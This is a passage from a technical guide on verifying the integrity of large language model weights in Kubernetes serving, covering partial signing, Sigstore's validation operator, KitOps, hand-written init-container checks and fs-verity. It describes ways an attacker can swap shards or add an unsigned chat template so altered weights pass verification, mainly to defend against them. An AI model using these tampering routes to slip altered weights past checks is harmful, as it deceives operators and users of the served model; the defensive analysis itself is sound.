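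The server reads the chat template, but if a publisher excludes it from signing because it changes often, anyone who can write to the repository can replace it and the signature will still verify. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack under this kind of partial signing, which the paper describes as common practice. The signature did not cover templates and metadata, which often change after signing. Signing the whole release and verifying it at inference time would have prevented the attack.

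Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the signer excluded, and the verifier skips them automatically. This is convenient for users, but unless someone reads the list, the team accepts the publisher's exclusions without reviewing them. A strict pipeline should extract the excluded paths and stop if any of them matters to the server.

The verifier's `--ignore_unsigned_files` option, also new in version 1.1.0, makes it ignore files that are in the directory but not in the signed list. This is the weaker test from the example above, $E \subseteq F$, so verification would still pass if someone added a chat_template.jinja.

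Teams have a legitimate reason to want such an option, because they add scan results, audit reports and further signatures to a model's directory after the publisher has signed it, and each addition breaks verification under the strict test. *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025) proposed skipping files with names such as `*.sigstore.json` by default. The maintainers put the change on hold in April 2026 until they had a general rule for exclusions. For now, a pipeline can keep such records in another directory, or copy only the signed files to production after the check. The second method also makes the lenient option safe, because the added template never leaves the pipeline.

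### Which publishers sign

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, and it calls itself the first major model hub to do so. Each signed model has a badge on its catalogue page. NVIDIA's announcement includes the example of a 131 GB Llama 3.1 model, which is about the size of the model in the running example. NVIDIA began signing before version 1.0 of the signing tool launched in April 2025. Version 1.0.1 restored support for older experimental signatures that were already in production use, but the release notes don't name the publishers that made them.

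IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may have breaking changes. Its instructions specify the identity to expect and IBM's own login service. They use version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's tool, released on 10 October 2025, so they date from then or later.

Google was prototyping signatures for its Kaggle model hub in 2025, according to HiddenLayer. Red Hat packages other publishers' models as modelcars and has an undated feature request, *Implement Model Signing and Security Process*, for a way to sign those packages. The request lists no completion date and excludes checks at run time.

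Most other models have no signature. In their June conference abstract, *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, Ayushi and Sharma (2026) of Red Hat write that container images get signed and verified but "AI models almost never do". They give no count, but their claim fits the short list of known signers. For most downloads from Hugging Face, the pipeline can't verify a publisher's signature in step 4, so it has to rely on a commit hash, digests from another source, or its own first download.

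The team can still add its own signature to the model after the import. That signature proves only that the pipeline accepted these files, but it lets later checks verify a single identity, whether or not the publisher signed the model.

### Quantised, merged and converted weights

Many servers don't load the files the publisher released. A team may quantise the weights, storing each number with fewer bits. At four bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 GB to about 35 GB, and every weight file changes, so the publisher's signature can't verify any of them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap" in the supply chain of quantised models.

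Merging an adapter has the same effect. In the common LoRA method, the adapter consists of two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, for each large weight matrix $W$ that it modifies. Merging computes

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor. An adapter of a few hundred megabytes can thus alter most of the 140 GB. Subtracting it again generally doesn't restore the original bytes, because the computer has rounded each sum to 16 bits. A verifier can't undo the merge and check the result against the publisher's list.

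Converting a checkpoint to another format also changes the digests, even if every weight keeps its value, but a program can load both versions and compare them tensor by tensor. Quantisation is harder to check this way. Simple rounding gives the same result each time, but some methods adjust the weights using sample data, so their output can depend on the data, the software version and the hardware.

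The pipeline therefore has to make the derived weights itself and sign them. It verifies the original weights against the publisher's signature, transforms that verified copy, tests the result, computes a new manifest and signs it with the team's identity. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each transformation requires a new measurement and a new signature. A model that a team fine-tunes, merges and quantises needs three measurements and three signatures if every stage is stored and reused.

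The new signature should come with a record of the original manifest's digest, the digest of any adapter, and the conversion tool's image and settings. Without this record, a team that learns of a flaw in the original model can't tell which of its derived models inherited it.

Bean's *OMS model signature and other attestations* argues for keeping this record in a separate signed statement, so that the team can add later statements without breaking the model's signature. But someone can delete a separate statement without invalidating anything, so Bean expects users to write policies that require it. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a wider scheme that links training data, quantisation and deployment, but it is a draft, not an adopted standard.

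A record of the parent weights is only as reliable as the pipeline that wrote it, because nobody can confirm from the digests alone that one set of weights came from another. If the transformation gives identical output each time, another team could repeat it and compare the results.

Many teams skip these steps and download somebody else's quantised copy from a hub. For security purposes, the uploader is then the publisher, whatever the model is called. The substitute in the Prime Intellect incident was also a modified public copy. If the original is signed, quantising it in the pipeline is safer than importing someone else's version, although it takes more computing time.

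### After promotion

The pipeline verifies the files when it reads them. A pod may load them six months later, so the time-of-check gap lasts as long as the copy is in use.

In the running example, the team gives the pipeline's identity permission to write to the bucket and the model servers permission to read it. These permissions usually leave other ways to change the files. Administrators of the cloud account can change the permissions. Replication and restore jobs may need write access. Anyone who can edit the pipeline's definition can make it upload any file, unless a second person has to approve the edit.

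Storage locks help with part of this problem. Amazon's Object Lock stops anyone from deleting or overwriting a stored version of a file for a set period. But someone with write access can still upload a newer version under the same name, and a program that requests the file by name gets the newest version. The lock preserves the original and the evidence, but it doesn't stop the next pod from loading the replacement.

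The bucket's permissions also don't protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. These copies may be in KServe's node cache, on a shared volume that one workload fills for others, or at a host path on a node's disk, and each location has its own write permissions. A job that can write to one of them can replace the weights there without touching the protected original. Teams add these copies to shorten start-up, so the clusters with the largest models are likely to have the most places where the files can change.

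A scheduled job can rehash the files in the bucket each night, which shortens the time since the last check from months to a day. This detects corruption and careless tampering, but an attacker can restore the original file before the next scan. To cover the caches, the job must also hash every copy on every node.

A check at import could not have detected the Prime Intellect swap if the intruder changed the files after the import.

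Published advice does not make clear whether one check is enough. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures each time a model is used, including when it is uploaded to a hub, selected for deployment or used as input for another model. A pipeline can cover the last two, but starting a pod is arguably a use too. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers have begun to sign models but that enforcement when a server downloads a model "remains manual". The closest existing system it identifies is Sigstore's validation operator, which adds a check to the pod.

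An import check plus an admission rule on the address leaves few ways to swap a file if pods read straight from one bucket and two people can change its permissions. When forty jobs can write to a shared cache, the import check still protects the team from bad files on the hub, but it does little to prevent a file from being swapped in the cache.

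## The case for verifying again in the pod before serving

The pipeline does not read the weights again after it uploads them, so supporters of a second check want it to run in the pod that loads them. Only a program in that pod can read the same files as the server, through the same mount, just before the server opens them.

By the time the check runs in the pod, Kubernetes has bound the claim to a volume and chosen a node, both of which the pod specification left open. With KServe, the download has also finished. A program in the pod can then hash the files in the directory without knowing how they got there. If the cached copy on one node is faulty, the check stops the replica on that node, and replicas on other nodes start normally.

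The check still misses weights streamed into GPU memory, adapters loaded after start-up and models that the server downloads for itself.

The pod check still depends on the earlier check in the pipeline, because it compares the files with a list of approved digests that the pipeline has to produce from files it has verified, scanned and tested. The pod check also slows startup, since every new pod reads all 140 GB before it can answer a request.

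### A hand-written check for the running example

A team can build the check from ordinary Linux commands and an init container. The pod specification for the chat service becomes:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: chat-70b
spec:
  initContainers:
  - name: verify-weights
    image: registry.example.com/verify-chat-70b@sha256:7d3a...90be
    volumeMounts:
    - name: weights
      mountPath: /models/chat-70b
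      subPath: chat-70b
      readOnly: true
  containers:
  - name: server
    image: registry.example.com/vllm@sha256:9b1e...47c2
    args: ["/models/chat-70b"]
    env:
    - name: HF_HUB_OFFLINE
      value: "1"
    volumeMounts:
    - name: weights
      mountPath: /models/chat-70b
      subPath: chat-70b
      readOnly: true
  volumes:
  - name: weights
    persistentVolumeClaim:
      claimName: model-store
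```

The verifier image contains two files that matter: the pipeline's manifest, at /trusted/manifest.sha256, and this script, which runs when the container starts:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
set -eu
export LC_ALL=C
cd /models/chat-70b

# Refuse symbolic links.
test -z "$(find . -type l)"

# The directory must hold exactly the listed files.
cut -c67- /trusted/manifest.sha256 | sort > /tmp/expected
find . ! -type d | cut -c3- | sort > /tmp/found
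diff /tmp/expected /tmp/found

# Every file must match its digest.
sha256sum --check --strict --quiet /trusted/manifest.sha256
```

The kubelet mounts the claim and starts verify-weights, but it does not start vLLM until that container exits with code 0. With `set -e`, the script exits with a non-zero code as soon as a command fails.

The script first refuses symbolic links, because the same link can lead to different files in different containers. For example, a link to /etc/template leads to the verifier's filesystem in one container and to vLLM's in the other.

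Next it compares the names, which is the half of the strict test, $E = F$, that `sha256sum --check` omits. In a manifest line, the file name starts at character 67, after the 64-character digest and the two-character separator. If someone has added chat_template.jinja, the script prints that name and stops before reading any weights.

The last command hashes the files. If a job has changed one byte in the twelfth of thirty shards, the command prints "model-00012-of-00030.safetensors: FAILED" and exits with code 1. If the pod's restart policy is Never, the pod then fails permanently. Otherwise, the kubelet retries the init container at growing intervals. Once an engineer restores the correct shard, the next attempt succeeds and vLLM starts without any change to the pod.

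In a rolling update, a Deployment keeps most of its old pods until new ones are ready, so a bad copy of a new model delays the update while customers go on using the old version. But when Kubernetes moves a pod to another node, the old pod doesn't keep running until the new one is ready, so the service loses a replica if the copy on the new node is bad.

### The verifier and the server must read the same files

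The check only helps if the server loads the directory that the verifier checked. If the whole volume were mounted at /models, the verifier could approve /models/chat-70b while an edited argument made vLLM load /models/chat-70b-test. The `subPath` lines reduce this risk by mounting only one directory of the volume, so vLLM cannot load the other models on it.

vLLM has other arguments that take paths, including ones for a separate tokenizer, a chat template and adapters. If any of these leads to a file outside the verified directory, the server loads that file unchecked. The same mismatch can come from the platform. The AWS operator that replaces model-weights with model-weights-copy would leave a hand-written verifier hashing the wrong volume, so the team has to read the final pod specification, after all the webhooks have edited it.

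The order of the init containers also matters because Kubernetes runs them one at a time in the order listed. If the verifier comes before KServe's storage initializer, it finds an empty directory. The script above would fail because every expected file is missing, but a script that only hashed the files present would pass.

Mounting the volume read-only in the server stops an intruder who controls vLLM from changing the files that later pods will load. Setting `readOnly: true` under `persistentVolumeClaim` makes every mount of that volume in the pod read-only, including those in containers that a webhook adds. Other pods can still write through their own mounts, and the init container cannot detect changes they make after it exits.

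The verifier image, like the vLLM image, needs to be referenced by digest, because a tag could be moved to an image whose script always exits with code 0. The script also belongs inside the image, because if it were in the pod specification, an image policy would verify the container's programs but not the commands that decide the result.

The variable HF_HUB_OFFLINE restricts Hugging Face's library to local files. This is useful even though vLLM receives a local path, because someone could leave out the first slash and write models/chat-70b. If that directory doesn't exist in vLLM's working directory, the library treats the path as a repository called chat-70b under the account models and tries to download it. Offline mode turns the typo into an error. A model's configuration file can also refer to Python code in another repository, which the manifest would not cover, and offline mode blocks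 that download too.

The variable affects only programs that use Hugging Face's library. A network policy, the Kubernetes object that restricts a pod's traffic, can stop any program in the pod from fetching other weights if the cluster's network software enforces such policies.

### Where to keep the trusted manifest

The manifest is easiest to store on the volume beside the weights, but there it gives no protection against an attacker, because anyone who can replace a shard can also hash the replacement and write the new digest into the manifest. Checking against it would still detect a damaged disk or an interrupted copy.

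In the example, the manifest is in the verifier's image. The digest in the pod specification then fixes every weight file, by a chain of hashes:

$$\text{image digest} \rightarrow \text{layer digest} \rightarrow \text{manifest} \rightarrow \text{digest of each weight file}$$

An ordinary image policy checks the first link at admission, the container runtime checks the second when it pulls the image, and the script checks the last. The policy therefore covers the weights indirectly, and nobody has to push 140 GB to a registry. Each model version does need its own small image. A manifest line takes about 100 bytes, so a list of forty files adds about 4 KB to the image.

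Mounting a ConfigMap into the verifier avoids the extra build, so one verifier image can serve every model. Kubernetes limits a ConfigMap to 1 MiB, which is ample. Every change to it goes through the API server, so the cluster's permissions and audit log cover it, unlike a write to the bucket. But anyone who can edit ConfigMaps in the namespace can approve their own weights. Marking the ConfigMap immutable prevents edits, but someone with the right permissions can still delete it and create another with the same name. Teams should give these permissions to the deployment pipeline, not to the jobs that write to the model store.

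The team can also leave the manifest on the volume and put only its digest in the pod specification, as an environment variable. An admission policy can compare that digest with a list of approved models, which it can't do with a file inside an image. The script has to copy the manifest to its own temporary directory, then hash and use only that copy. Otherwise someone could replace the manifest after the script had checked it.

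With a signed manifest, such as a file in the OpenSSF Model Signing format, only a public key or an identity has to be trusted. Sigstore's verify command takes the model directory, the signature file, the expected identity and the login service that confirms it. The model directory and signature file can come from the untrusted volume, but the identity and login service have to come from the image, a ConfigMap or the pod specification.

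Checking for a signing identity instead of a fixed digest lets the team release a new version of a model without changing any cluster settings. However, the check then accepts everything the identity's holder has ever signed, including versions the team has withdrawn, whereas a digest matches only one version of one model.

| Place for the trusted list | Who can make altered weights pass | Change needed for a new model version |
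|---|---|---|
| On the volume, beside the weights | Anyone who can replace the weights | A new list on the volume |
| In the verifier's image | Someone who can edit the deployment and get another image past the image policy | A small new image and its digest in the pod specification |
| In a ConfigMap | Someone who can edit or replace ConfigMaps in the namespace | A new ConfigMap |
| On the volume, with its digest in the pod specification | Someone who can edit the deployment | A new digest in the pod specification |
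| On the volume, signed, with the signer's identity in a trusted place | Someone who can sign as that identity or edit the identity; anyone who can write to the volume can restore an old signed version | None |

### The Sigstore model validation operator

A team with one model can maintain its own script. A company with many teams would want every model server to get the same check without each team writing it. Sigstore's model validation operator does this by adding an init container to pods that carry a certain label. (An operator is a program that runs in the cluster and manages one kind of task.)

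The trusted settings are in a ModelValidation object, a type that the operator adds to Kubernetes. For the running example, in the format that Sigstore first published, it would look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: rhtas.redhat.com/v1alpha1
kind: ModelValidation
metadata:
  name: chat-70b
spec:
  config:
    sigstoreConfig:
      certificateIdentity: "<identity of the import job>"
      certificateOidcIssuer: "<login service that confirms it>"
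  model:
    path: /models/chat-70b
    signaturePath: /models/chat-70b/model.sig
```

Sigstore's own sample needs correcting before use because it repeats the field name certificateIdentity inside the value and isn't valid YAML. The object can hold a certificate authority or a key instead of an identity. The section for a key is called privateKeyConfig, but its sample path leads to a public key, which is all a verifier needs.

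The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The pipeline signs the model with Sigstore's command-line tool, which produces model.sig. The tool also comes as a container image, so the job doesn't need a matching Python installation.
2. The pipeline copies the model and its signature to storage that pods can mount: a persistent volume, or a bucket that the cluster presents as a file system.
3. An administrator installs the operator and creates the ModelValidation object in the namespace where the model server will run.
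4. A user creates a pod with the label `validation.rhtas.redhat.com/ml: "true"`. In a Deployment, the label has to be in the template for its pods.
5. During admission, the API server calls the operator's mutating webhook. The webhook sees the label and adds an init container to the pod.
6. On the node, that container mounts the model and the signature and runs the command-line tool with the settings from the ModelValidation object.
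7. If the signature and every digest match, the container exits successfully and the model server starts. If anything fails, the container exits with an error and the server does not start.

In this design, the signature can safely be stored beside the weights, because someone who replaces both still can't sign as the identity in the ModelValidation object. Anyone who can edit that object can change the identity, so it needs the same protection as a ConfigMap that holds a manifest. The object also contains a model path separate from the one in the server's arguments, and Sigstore's description of the webhook includes no check that the two match. If the arguments point to a different directory, the operator approves one model and the server loads another.

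Sigstore also describes an optional way to sign a model inside the cluster. A user starts a pod that mounts the claim, opens a shell in it and runs the signing tool. This is convenient for a trial, but the tool signs whatever is on the shared volume at that moment. If a job has already replaced a shard, the user puts a valid signature on the replacement.

Descriptions of the operator can mislead readers about when the check happens. Red Hat's product catalogue says it lets only proven models be "admitted into the cluster", and Ayushi and Sharma include it in their conference demonstration for "admission time verification". At admission, the webhook adds an init container to the pod. That container reads the weights later, on the node, after the API server has stored the pod. If a user deploys an altered model, the cluster therefore accepts the pod, and the error appears only in the pod's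 status and the init container's log.

Ayushi and Sharma combine the operator with Kyverno policies that block workloads with unsigned models. This combination makes sense because the operator ignores pods without the label, so something else has to require the label.

### Early limits and Red Hat's preview

Sigstore called the operator an early proof of concept when it introduced it. The software was at version 1.0.1, but the developers numbered it to match the signing tool and still classed it as alpha. They listed several restrictions:

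- The operator verified models on mounted volumes only. It could not check an OCI artifact in a registry or a model behind a remote interface.
- A namespace could have only one ModelValidation object.
- The label had to be on the pod when the user created it. A label added later had no effect until something recreated the pod.

The restriction to one object is awkward for a company that serves several models from one namespace. The object holds one path and one expected signer, so every labelled pod gets the same check. If a second service kept its model in /models/translate, the init container would still look in /models/chat-70b and presumably fail. The teams would have to mount all their models at the same path and sign them with the same identity, or use a separate namespace for each model.

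Red Hat includes the operator in Trusted Artifact Signer, its commercial package of Sigstore software for OpenShift. It added the operator in version 1.3 as a Technology Preview, according to the *Release Notes*. Red Hat does not provide production support for such features, warns that they may be incomplete and recommends against using them in production.

The operator was still a preview in the latest update, which Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026) announced on 5 August 2026. The update is part of Trusted Artifact Signer 1.4.3 and works with OpenShift versions 4.16 to 4.22, including clusters without an internet connection. Its images are for amd64 processors only and include a separate agent image, presumably for the program that runs inside the pods. Red Hat's *Trusted Artifact Signer components and version numbers* lists the operator as version 1.1.1 in the 1.4 series.

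The signing tool is at a later release stage than the operator. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:50904* (2026), from the same day, announces the general availability of the command-line image, though the overview of version 1.4 in Red Hat's *Introduction* still lists signing and verifying models as a preview. The same overview lists Sigstore's policy-controller as generally available. A company that buys this product therefore gets production support for refusing an unsigned container image, but not yet for refusing unsigned weights on a volume.

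Red Hat has considered adding the check to Advanced Cluster Security, its product for finding and blocking insecure workloads across clusters. The feature request, Red Hat's *[Placeholder] ACS Support for LLM Model Signature Validation Early-Preview*, is unresolved and mostly blank, but it does raise the problem of how the product would recognise that a workload contains a model. A model on a volume looks like any other directory, whereas a container image has its own field. The operator avoids this problem by having people label the pods.

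A company can run the open-source operator today, and its design is simple enough to review. Because the operator is still in preview, a team that depends on the check should test the installed version with an altered byte, an added file, a missing signature, and two models in one namespace. It should also look up the current names of the label and the object, since an alpha interface can change between releases.

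### Continuous mode

The operator also has a continuous mode, which adds a sidecar (a helper container that runs beside the model server) to repeat the verification while the server is running. If a check fails, the sidecar logs the failure and reports that it is not ready, but it keeps running.

Kubernetes counts a pod as ready only if all its containers are ready. A Service, the Kubernetes object that distributes requests among a group of pods, sends new requests only to the ready ones. A failed check therefore keeps new customer requests from reaching the pod without stopping the server.

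Suppose the chat service starts on Monday and a job overwrites one shard on the shared volume on Wednesday. vLLM copied the weights into GPU memory on Monday and doesn't read the files again, so its answers are still correct. The sidecar's next check fails, and the Service stops sending requests to a working server, even though the overwritten shard won't matter until something loads the files again.

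If vLLM crashes on Thursday, the kubelet restarts its container without running the init containers again, and vLLM loads the altered shard. In continuous mode the pod is already out of the Service by then, so customers who go through the Service don't get answers from the altered model. Without the sidecar, the restarted server would answer their requests with the altered model.

The protection still has gaps. Readiness affects only routing, so a program that connects directly to the pod's address still gets an answer, and the server finishes the requests it has already begun. If the altered file is a pickle file, the attacker's code runs as soon as vLLM restarts and loads it, with any credentials the pod holds. The checks also miss a file that is changed and then restored between them.

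Continuous mode adds a risk when replicas share a volume, because anyone who can write to the volume can take the service offline at once. Every replica mounts the same files, so a single altered byte makes every sidecar fail and leaves the Service with no ready pods. Without the sidecars, the running servers would keep using the weights already in memory. A company that values correct answers over availability may accept this risk.

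An administrator might want a stronger response than a log entry, such as stopping the server. Restarting only the vLLM container would make things worse, because it would load the altered files. Deleting the pod is safer, because the replacement pod runs the init container again, fails the check and stays down until someone repairs the volume. An alert on the sidecar's log or on the pod's readiness gives an engineer time to repair the files while the servers still hold good weights.

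### The KitOps init container

KitOps is an open-source tool that packages a model with its configuration, data and prompts as an OCI artifact, which the project calls a ModelKit. Its init container downloads a ModelKit in the pod, so it combines packaging with a check on the node and needs neither image volumes nor an operator. The procedure in KitOps' *Deploying a ModelKit to Kubernetes with the Kit Init Container* has four steps:

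1. The user adds an empty volume to the pod and mounts it in the init container and the model server.
2. The user sets the environment variable MODELKIT_REF to the package's address in a registry. Other variables set the destination directory and limit which parts to unpack, for example only the model.
3. If the user has also set a public key, or a signer's identity and login service, the init container verifies the package's Cosign signature.
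4. The init container unpacks the files into the shared volume and exits. The model server starts and reads them like any other local files.

While unpacking, KitOps compares the digest of every item with the value in the package's manifest, and stops with an error if any digest doesn't match. The user doesn't have to write a script or keep a list of digests. As with KServe's storage initializer, the files go into a volume that no other pod can mount, so far fewer people and jobs can change the weights between the check and the load than with a shared claim.

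The digest comparison shows that the files match the manifest the registry returned, but not that anyone approved that manifest. Confirming approval requires either a digest in MODELKIT_REF or the signature check, which KitOps makes optional. The KitOps complete pod example and Deployment example both omit the signature check, and the Deployment requests its model by the tag `latest`, so its replicas could serve different models.

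KitOps recommends replacing the `latest` tag on the init container's own image with a version tag such as `v1.5.1`. That prevents surprise upgrades, but a tag can be moved to a different image, so a digest is better here too. For the signature check, KitOps suggests storing the Cosign key in a Kubernetes Secret. The key is public, so the risk is that someone replaces it, and the team should check who can edit Secrets in that namespace.

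A ModelKit is an OCI artifact, but an image policy is unlikely to check it because its address appears in an environment variable rather than an image field. The policy would verify the KitOps image but not the ModelKit that the image downloads. A custom admission rule could require MODELKIT_REF to contain a digest and the Cosign variables to be set.

KitOps warns that empty volumes have limitations with large models. With an empty volume, each pod also downloads and stores its own copy of the model. The tutorial suggests a persistent volume claim for data that should outlive the pod. That avoids repeated downloads only if the init container reuses the files already on the claim, and the signature check on the package would then miss any changes made to those files after they were downloaded. A team that reuses the files needs a check that hashes them at every start, as the hand-written script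 does.

### The operator's roadmap and the packaging view

According to Sigstore's roadmap for the operator, which runs from April 2025 through 2026 and beyond, Kubernetes has no standard way to validate models, whether they come from volumes, OCI images or remote interfaces. In the longer term, the developers plan to move much of the work out of the pod.

They want to check the signed manifests of models packaged as OCI artifacts, which they expect could shorten start-up considerably. They also want to connect the operator to policy-controller, so the cluster could refuse an unsigned or altered model at admission.

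Whether an admission webhook can reject a 140 GB model depends on how the model is packaged, because the webhook has time to read a manifest but not the weights. The developers have also discussed a storage service that would read volumes for an admission controller, but the files could still change after the service reads them.

The webhook would also need a verifier it can call directly. The original operator runs Sigstore's Python command-line tool as a separate program, but Kubernetes software is mostly written in Go, so the roadmap includes a Go version of the tool. Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:50910* (2026) released one as a preview in August 2026. The remaining plans are for trust rules that apply across many namespaces and for separate settings for each tenant of a shared cluster, which would remove the restriction to one object per namespace.

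The operator's developers concede to people who want to package weights as images that hashing every file in every pod is slow, that rejecting a pod at admission is better than letting it fail on the node, and that a registry digest makes both problems easier to solve. A team that already stores its models in a registry and mounts them as image volumes has little reason to add the operator to those pods.

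The runtime verifies a package's layers as it pulls them, whereas a check in the pod reads the unpacked files. The runtime does not reread those files when a later pod on the same node mounts them, so it would miss a change to them, though making such a change requires control of the node.

Packaging also doesn't help with models kept outside the registry. Teams will keep using shared claims and node caches for weights that change often, models too large for their registry, and copies that start faster from a local disk. In those cases, the manifest check in the pod is the only one of these methods that reads the files after the last scheduled writer has finished.

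## The case for verifying at every read or before releasing a key

In the running example, the init container hashes all 140 GB and exits before vLLM opens the files. If another pod can write to the volume, it can change the files in between. A better script cannot prevent this, because the server reads the files again after the script has finished. A stricter approach therefore checks the data on every read, so that the server receives either the approved bytes or an error. A related approach encrypts the weights and withholds the key until the hardware has confirmed which software the pod is running.

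### A swap between the check and the load

Suppose the claim model-store is backed by a shared file server, the verifier hashes 0.5 GB per second, and an import job in another pod mounts the same files with write access.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The kubelet starts the init container. |
| 09:00:09 | The init container finishes the first of thirty shards, and the digest matches. |
| 09:04:40 | The last digest matches, and the init container exits with code 0. |
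| 09:04:43 | The import job overwrites shard 12. |
| 09:04:45 | The kubelet starts vLLM. |
| 09:05:30 | vLLM loads the altered shard and begins to answer requests. |
| Three weeks later | vLLM crashes. The kubelet restarts its container without the init container, and vLLM loads whatever the volume holds by then. |

The pod's status shows a successful check and a healthy server throughout.

The import job did not have to wait for the check to finish. The verifier never goes back to a shard it has hashed, so the first shard was open to change from 09:00:09. For each file $i$, the time-of-check gap is

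$$g_i = t_{\text{load}}(i) - t_{\text{hash}}(i)$$

The first shard's gap lasts more than four and a half minutes, and it is longer with a larger model or slower storage. An attacker needs far less time. Unit 42's program replaced a file in Google's bucket 1.4 seconds after the upload.

The swap sometimes fails by luck, because Linux keeps recently read file data in memory and vLLM may get the verified bytes from there. A team cannot rely on this, because the kernel discards cached data when memory runs short, and a network file system normally fetches a file again once it detects a change.

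### Ways to stop the files from changing

The most direct remedy is to give the pod a private copy of the weights. An init container copies them into an empty volume that only this pod mounts, then hashes the copy. If it hashes the shared files before copying them, they can still change between the two steps. The KitOps init container also gives the pod a private copy, because it unpacks the model into an empty volume.

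Doubleword, which makes software for serving models, also uses an init container to copy weights into an empty volume, but from a prebuilt image. Its sample configuration then mounts the copy in the server with write access, so an intruder who controls vLLM could alter the files that vLLM will load after its next restart. A read-only mount would help here because the server is the only remaining program in the pod that could write to the copy. Each pod's private copy takes up 140 GB of disk space and takes time to write.

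A snapshot is a storage system's frozen record of a volume at one moment, and it usually takes up little extra space at first. Kubernetes can create a new claim from a snapshot, but the new claim is an ordinary volume that pods can write to. That claim closes the gap only if the verifier and the server both use it and no other pod mounts it with write access.

Storage can also block writes. A file server can give every cluster node read-only access to the model directory, while the import job writes through a separate path that only the pipeline can reach. The file server has to block deletions and renames too, since an attacker can replace a file without editing it. A bucket gives similar protection if it keeps old versions and the model server requests an exact version number instead of just a name.

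Mounting a volume read-only in one pod does not protect the weights after they are checked, because other pods may still be able to write to the volume. The example pod in Sigstore's announcement of its validation operator does not mount the volume read-only, so the model server itself could write to the files that the operator had just checked. The ReadOnlyMany access mode does not prevent such writes either, because Kubernetes uses access modes to match claims with volumes and does not enforce write protection after mounting.

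Image volumes stop other pods from changing the weights, but the container runtime checks the layers only during the pull. If the disk damages a weight months later, the image digest in the pod specification stays the same and new pods load the damaged file, unless the node has one of the mechanisms described below.

### fs-verity: a check on each page of a file

Linux can attach the check to the file with a feature called fs-verity. The kernel documentation that accompanies Debian's copy of Linux 6.17 explains how it works in *fsverity.rst*.

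When a program enables fs-verity on a file, the kernel divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and computes a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of each. It packs these hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block, hashes those blocks, and repeats until one block remains. The hashes form a Merkle tree, and the hash of the last block is its root. The file's fs-verity digest is a hash of the root together with the file size and a few settings. The kernel stores the tree on disk with the file and makes the file's contents permanently read-only.

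For the weights in the running example, the lowest level of the trees takes up

$$\frac{140 \times 10^9}{4096} \approx 34.2\ \text{million blocks}, \qquad 34.2\ \text{million} \times 32\ \text{bytes} \approx 1.09\ \text{GB}$$

Each higher level is 128 times smaller, so all levels together come to $140/127 \approx 1.10$ GB, or about 0.8 percent of the weights.

Suppose vLLM then asks for a block of shard 12, which is about 4.7 GB:

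1. The kernel reads the 4,096 bytes from disk and hashes them.
2. It compares the result with the stored hash in the lowest level of the shard's tree.
3. It checks that level's block against the level above, and so on up to the root. This tree has three levels, with about 8,900 hash blocks, then 70, then one.
4. If everything matches, vLLM gets the data. Otherwise the read fails with an error.

The kernel stops climbing the hash tree as soon as it reaches a hash block that it has already verified. When a server reads a file from start to finish, the first hash block it checks is already verified for 127 of every 128 data blocks, so the tree adds less than one percent to the work of hashing the file. Random reads have more overhead.

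The kernel repeats the check whenever it fetches the data from disk again. It does not recheck data still in its memory cache from an earlier verified read. If vLLM restarts three weeks later, the contents it reads from this file are therefore still verified, which no init container can guarantee.

If the check fails while a program has the file mapped into memory, as loaders of safetensors files commonly do, the program receives a signal that normally kills it, so the operator sees vLLM crash with a bus error partway through loading. Loaders that use direct I/O to bypass the kernel's cache still work, but the kernel switches them to ordinary reads, which may be slower.

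### What fs-verity leaves to the operator

The tree is stored beside the data, so an attacker who writes a new file can also have the kernel build a new tree for it. The digest needs to be compared with a trusted list. The pipeline has to compute this list separately, because an fs-verity digest differs from the plain SHA-256 digest that Hugging Face displays and that a signed model manifest normally contains. The standard utility does the work:

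```sh
# In the pipeline, on the verified copy
fsverity digest *.safetensors *.json > manifest.fsverity

# On each node, once for every file
fsverity enable model-00012-of-00030.safetensors

# Before serving: print the digest that the kernel enforces
fsverity measure model-00012-of-00030.safetensors
```

The last command is equally fast for a file of any size. On a node that keeps a cached copy for weeks, the init container in each new pod could check thirty digests almost instantly, instead of reading 140 GB that vLLM then has to read again.

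The saving starts only after the first copy, because the kernel has to read the whole file on the node to build the tree and does not accept one that the pipeline built in advance. Copying a file or restoring it from a backup also drops the protection, so every node has to enable it again.

fs-verity also protects a file's contents but not its name. Another pod with write access to the directory can't edit a protected shard, but it can delete the shard and put an ordinary file in its place. If it does so after the init container has measured the digests, vLLM opens the replacement, and the gap is back. A wrapper around the server could open each file first, measure the open file and pass that same open file to the loader. Alternatively, a trusted program on the node could create hard links to the protected files in a directory that only one pod can see. The pod would then have a private set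 of names for immutable contents, without a second copy of the weights.

The kernel can check signatures on fs-verity digests by itself when a program opens a file, but Debian's copy of the documentation urges great care with this option. The option does not require files to have fs-verity enabled, so an attacker can still substitute an ordinary file. The kernel also accepts any trusted key for any protected file on the machine and ignores certificate expiry dates.

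### File systems and network volumes

fs-verity needs support from the file system. As of Linux 6.17, ext4, f2fs and btrfs had it, and an administrator has to turn it on for an existing ext4 disk. XFS, the default on Red Hat's Linux, did not. Albershteyn (2026), in *[v10,00/22] fs-verity support for XFS with post EOF merkle tree*, posted the tenth version of a proposed implementation in May. Brauner (2026), in *[GIT PULL 13/16 for v7.2] vfs iomap*, submitted some of the groundwork for Linux 7.2 in June. syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), a log from an automated kernel tester, shows the XFS patches under examination on 11 July.

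Network volumes are a bigger difficulty because many pods can write to the same weights. In Linux 6.17, only file systems that store data on local disks support fs-verity, though according to the documentation a remote file system could add it in principle. A file server could enable fs-verity on its own ext4 disk, which would stop clients from editing the contents of a protected shard. But the server's kernel would do the checking, so the node running vLLM would have to trust whatever arrived over the network.

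The feature therefore suits a cache on the node's own disk much better than a shared claim. If the weights are on a shared claim, a team that wants every read verified has to copy them to the node first or package them as a disk image.

### dm-verity: one root hash for a whole disk image

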